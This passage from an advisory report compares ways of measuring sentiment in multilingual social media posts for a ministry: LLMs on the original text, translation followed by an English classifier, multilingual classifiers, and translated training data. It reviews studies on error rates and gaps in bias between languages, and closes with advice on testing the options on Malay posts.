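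Rathje and colleagues did not test translated text. In *Comparison of commercial decoder-only large language models for multilingual sentiment analysis*, Burns and Kelsey (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini against word lists and older neural networks, using short texts in seven languages and Google translations of those texts. On the original texts, the language models were the most accurate method in every language except French, where an older network did best.

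The evidence is more mixed for stance and similar tasks. In *SWARM*, the study of Russian propaganda, scores were almost the same for translations and originals. Milano and colleagues preferred the original Luxembourgish, even though GPT-5 did slightly better in English.

A South African study comes closest to the ministry's plan. In *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges*, Mabokela, Schlippe and Wölfel (2025) used five older language models to label 16,787 tweets in English, Sepedi and Setswana about ten areas of government, including transport.

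| Language | GPT-4 error rate | Error rate of the five models' majority vote | Average sentiment score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 8.6% | 0.4% | −0.18 |
| Sepedi | 7.0% | 0.7% | −0.29 |
| Setswana | 7.3% | 0.6% | −0.01 |

The sentiment score for a topic is

score = (positive tweets − negative tweets) / all tweets

One wrong label changes the numerator of this fraction by at most 2, when a positive tweet is labelled negative or the reverse. An error rate of *e* can therefore move the score by at most 2*e*. With the majority vote, this limit is 0.014 for Sepedi and 0.012 for Setswana, far too little to create the 0.28 gap between them. If the error rates are right, the tweets themselves differ in sentiment. Mabokela and colleagues could not tell whether this difference reflects culture and language or worse public services for Sepedi speakers.

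The error rates may be too low to rely on, though. GPT-4's F1 was 0.953 in both Sepedi and Setswana, while no version of GPT reached 0.7 in any of the eight African languages that Rathje and colleagues tested. The South African tweets or their labels were probably much easier. The majority vote's error rate of below 1% is also surprising, because five models that are each wrong about a tenth of the time can achieve that only if they rarely make the same mistakes.

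### Unequal errors without translation

A multilingual classifier can produce a large gap between languages without any translation. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin applied one to 12,933 chatbot answers about 20 brands. It gave negative scores to 36.48% of the English answers, compared with 0.68% of the answers in seven other languages. It labelled 63% of the English answers neutral, compared with 96% of the non-English ones.

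The English answers may really have been more critical. But the classifier had learned sentiment from tweets in eight languages, and English was the only one the study used, so it may have defaulted to "neutral" in the study's other languages. The answers were also much longer than tweets, and the classifier received only the beginning of each long answer, which could affect languages differently. Żatuchin had no human labels and could not separate these explanations.

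Stronger models reduce such gaps but may not remove them. Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026), in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, gave three leading language models 500 French and 500 Japanese product reviews in February 2026. They also tested mDeBERTa, a smaller multilingual classifier. Exactly half the reviews in each language were negative, so the share each model labelled negative should be 50%. That share is calculated here from the error counts.

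| Model | Accuracy, French | Accuracy, Japanese | Labelled negative, French | Labelled negative, Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.4% | 96.0% | 52.8% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 96.2% | 52.4% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.4% | 96.0% | 53.8% | 51.6% |
| mDeBERTa | 92.2% | 88.4% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

French reviewers falsely appear about two points more negative than Japanese reviewers with the language models, and about four points more negative with mDeBERTa. The two-point gap could be due to chance with this many reviews, and both gaps are small compared with those in many of the translation studies.

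The language models and mDeBERTa made mistakes for different reasons. Most of the positive French reviews that the language models labelled negative contained words such as *mais* ("but") or *problème*. The researchers based the correct labels on star ratings, so a four-star review that mostly describes a fault counts as positive, and some of these mistakes may be reasonable. mDeBERTa labelled 39 negative Japanese reviews as positive. Nearly all of them expressed criticism indirectly, for example by praising the design first. The language models labelled more than 80% of these 39 reviews correctly.

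Low-resource languages may fare worse. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label English social media posts and their Google translations into Swahili. Accuracy fell from 90.3% in English to 82.3% in Swahili for detecting a source of stress, and from 96.4% to 92.4% for detecting whether a post concerned COVID-19. Nobody checked the translations, so some of the loss may come from translation errors rather than from Claude. Posts originally written in Swahili, with slang and local references, could also be harder to label than translated ones.

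One reason for such differences is that language models tend to classify text in a language better when their internal representations of that language are closer to those of English. Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, found that this closeness also predicted translation quality. They take this as evidence that the models use English internally as an intermediate language. Skipping translation may therefore not remove the advantage of languages that resemble English.

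### When to use each option

**A large language model on the original posts** is a good first choice for sentiment and stance in widely used languages, especially when posts contain slang, irony or unusual spelling. Malay probably belongs in this group, given how well GPT-4 Turbo did on Indonesian tweets. The ministry should keep to one version of the model, and labelling millions of posts may be expensive.

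Translating text and then using an English classifier makes more sense when the only good tool is in English, or when a language model handles the source language much worse than a translator does. Translation also suits topic models, which need a common vocabulary. Uniyal and colleagues tried modelling topics in the original languages and found the results noisy. For sentiment, translation works best when the team can train the classifier on translated text.

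**A multilingual classifier** is cheap to run on a large collection, but it needs labelled examples in the languages being compared, not just in English. The number of training languages needed depends on the task. *Learning the Topic, Not the Language* (Nasuto, Iacus and colleagues, 2025) trained small Llama models to classify tweets about immigration in 13 languages. Training in one or two languages was enough for the models to recognise the topic in the others, but training in more languages improved stance classification. Topics also seem easier for larger models to classify. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Gemini 2.0 sorted Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic texts by topic about as well as English ones.

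**Translating the training data** suits a project with one or two source languages, a large English dataset and a good existing model for each language. Adding even a few hundred original posts labelled by speakers of the language would expose the classifier to shorthand that translated examples lack. The team also needs original posts for testing, because a test on translations would not show whether the classifier can handle that shorthand.

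The ministry could choose by testing two or more options on the 500 Malay posts it needs to label anyway. It should compare each option's false positive and false negative rates with those for English, since the most accurate option may not give the fairest comparison between languages. It can use different options for different languages, provided it corrects each language's results with a random sample of hand labels.
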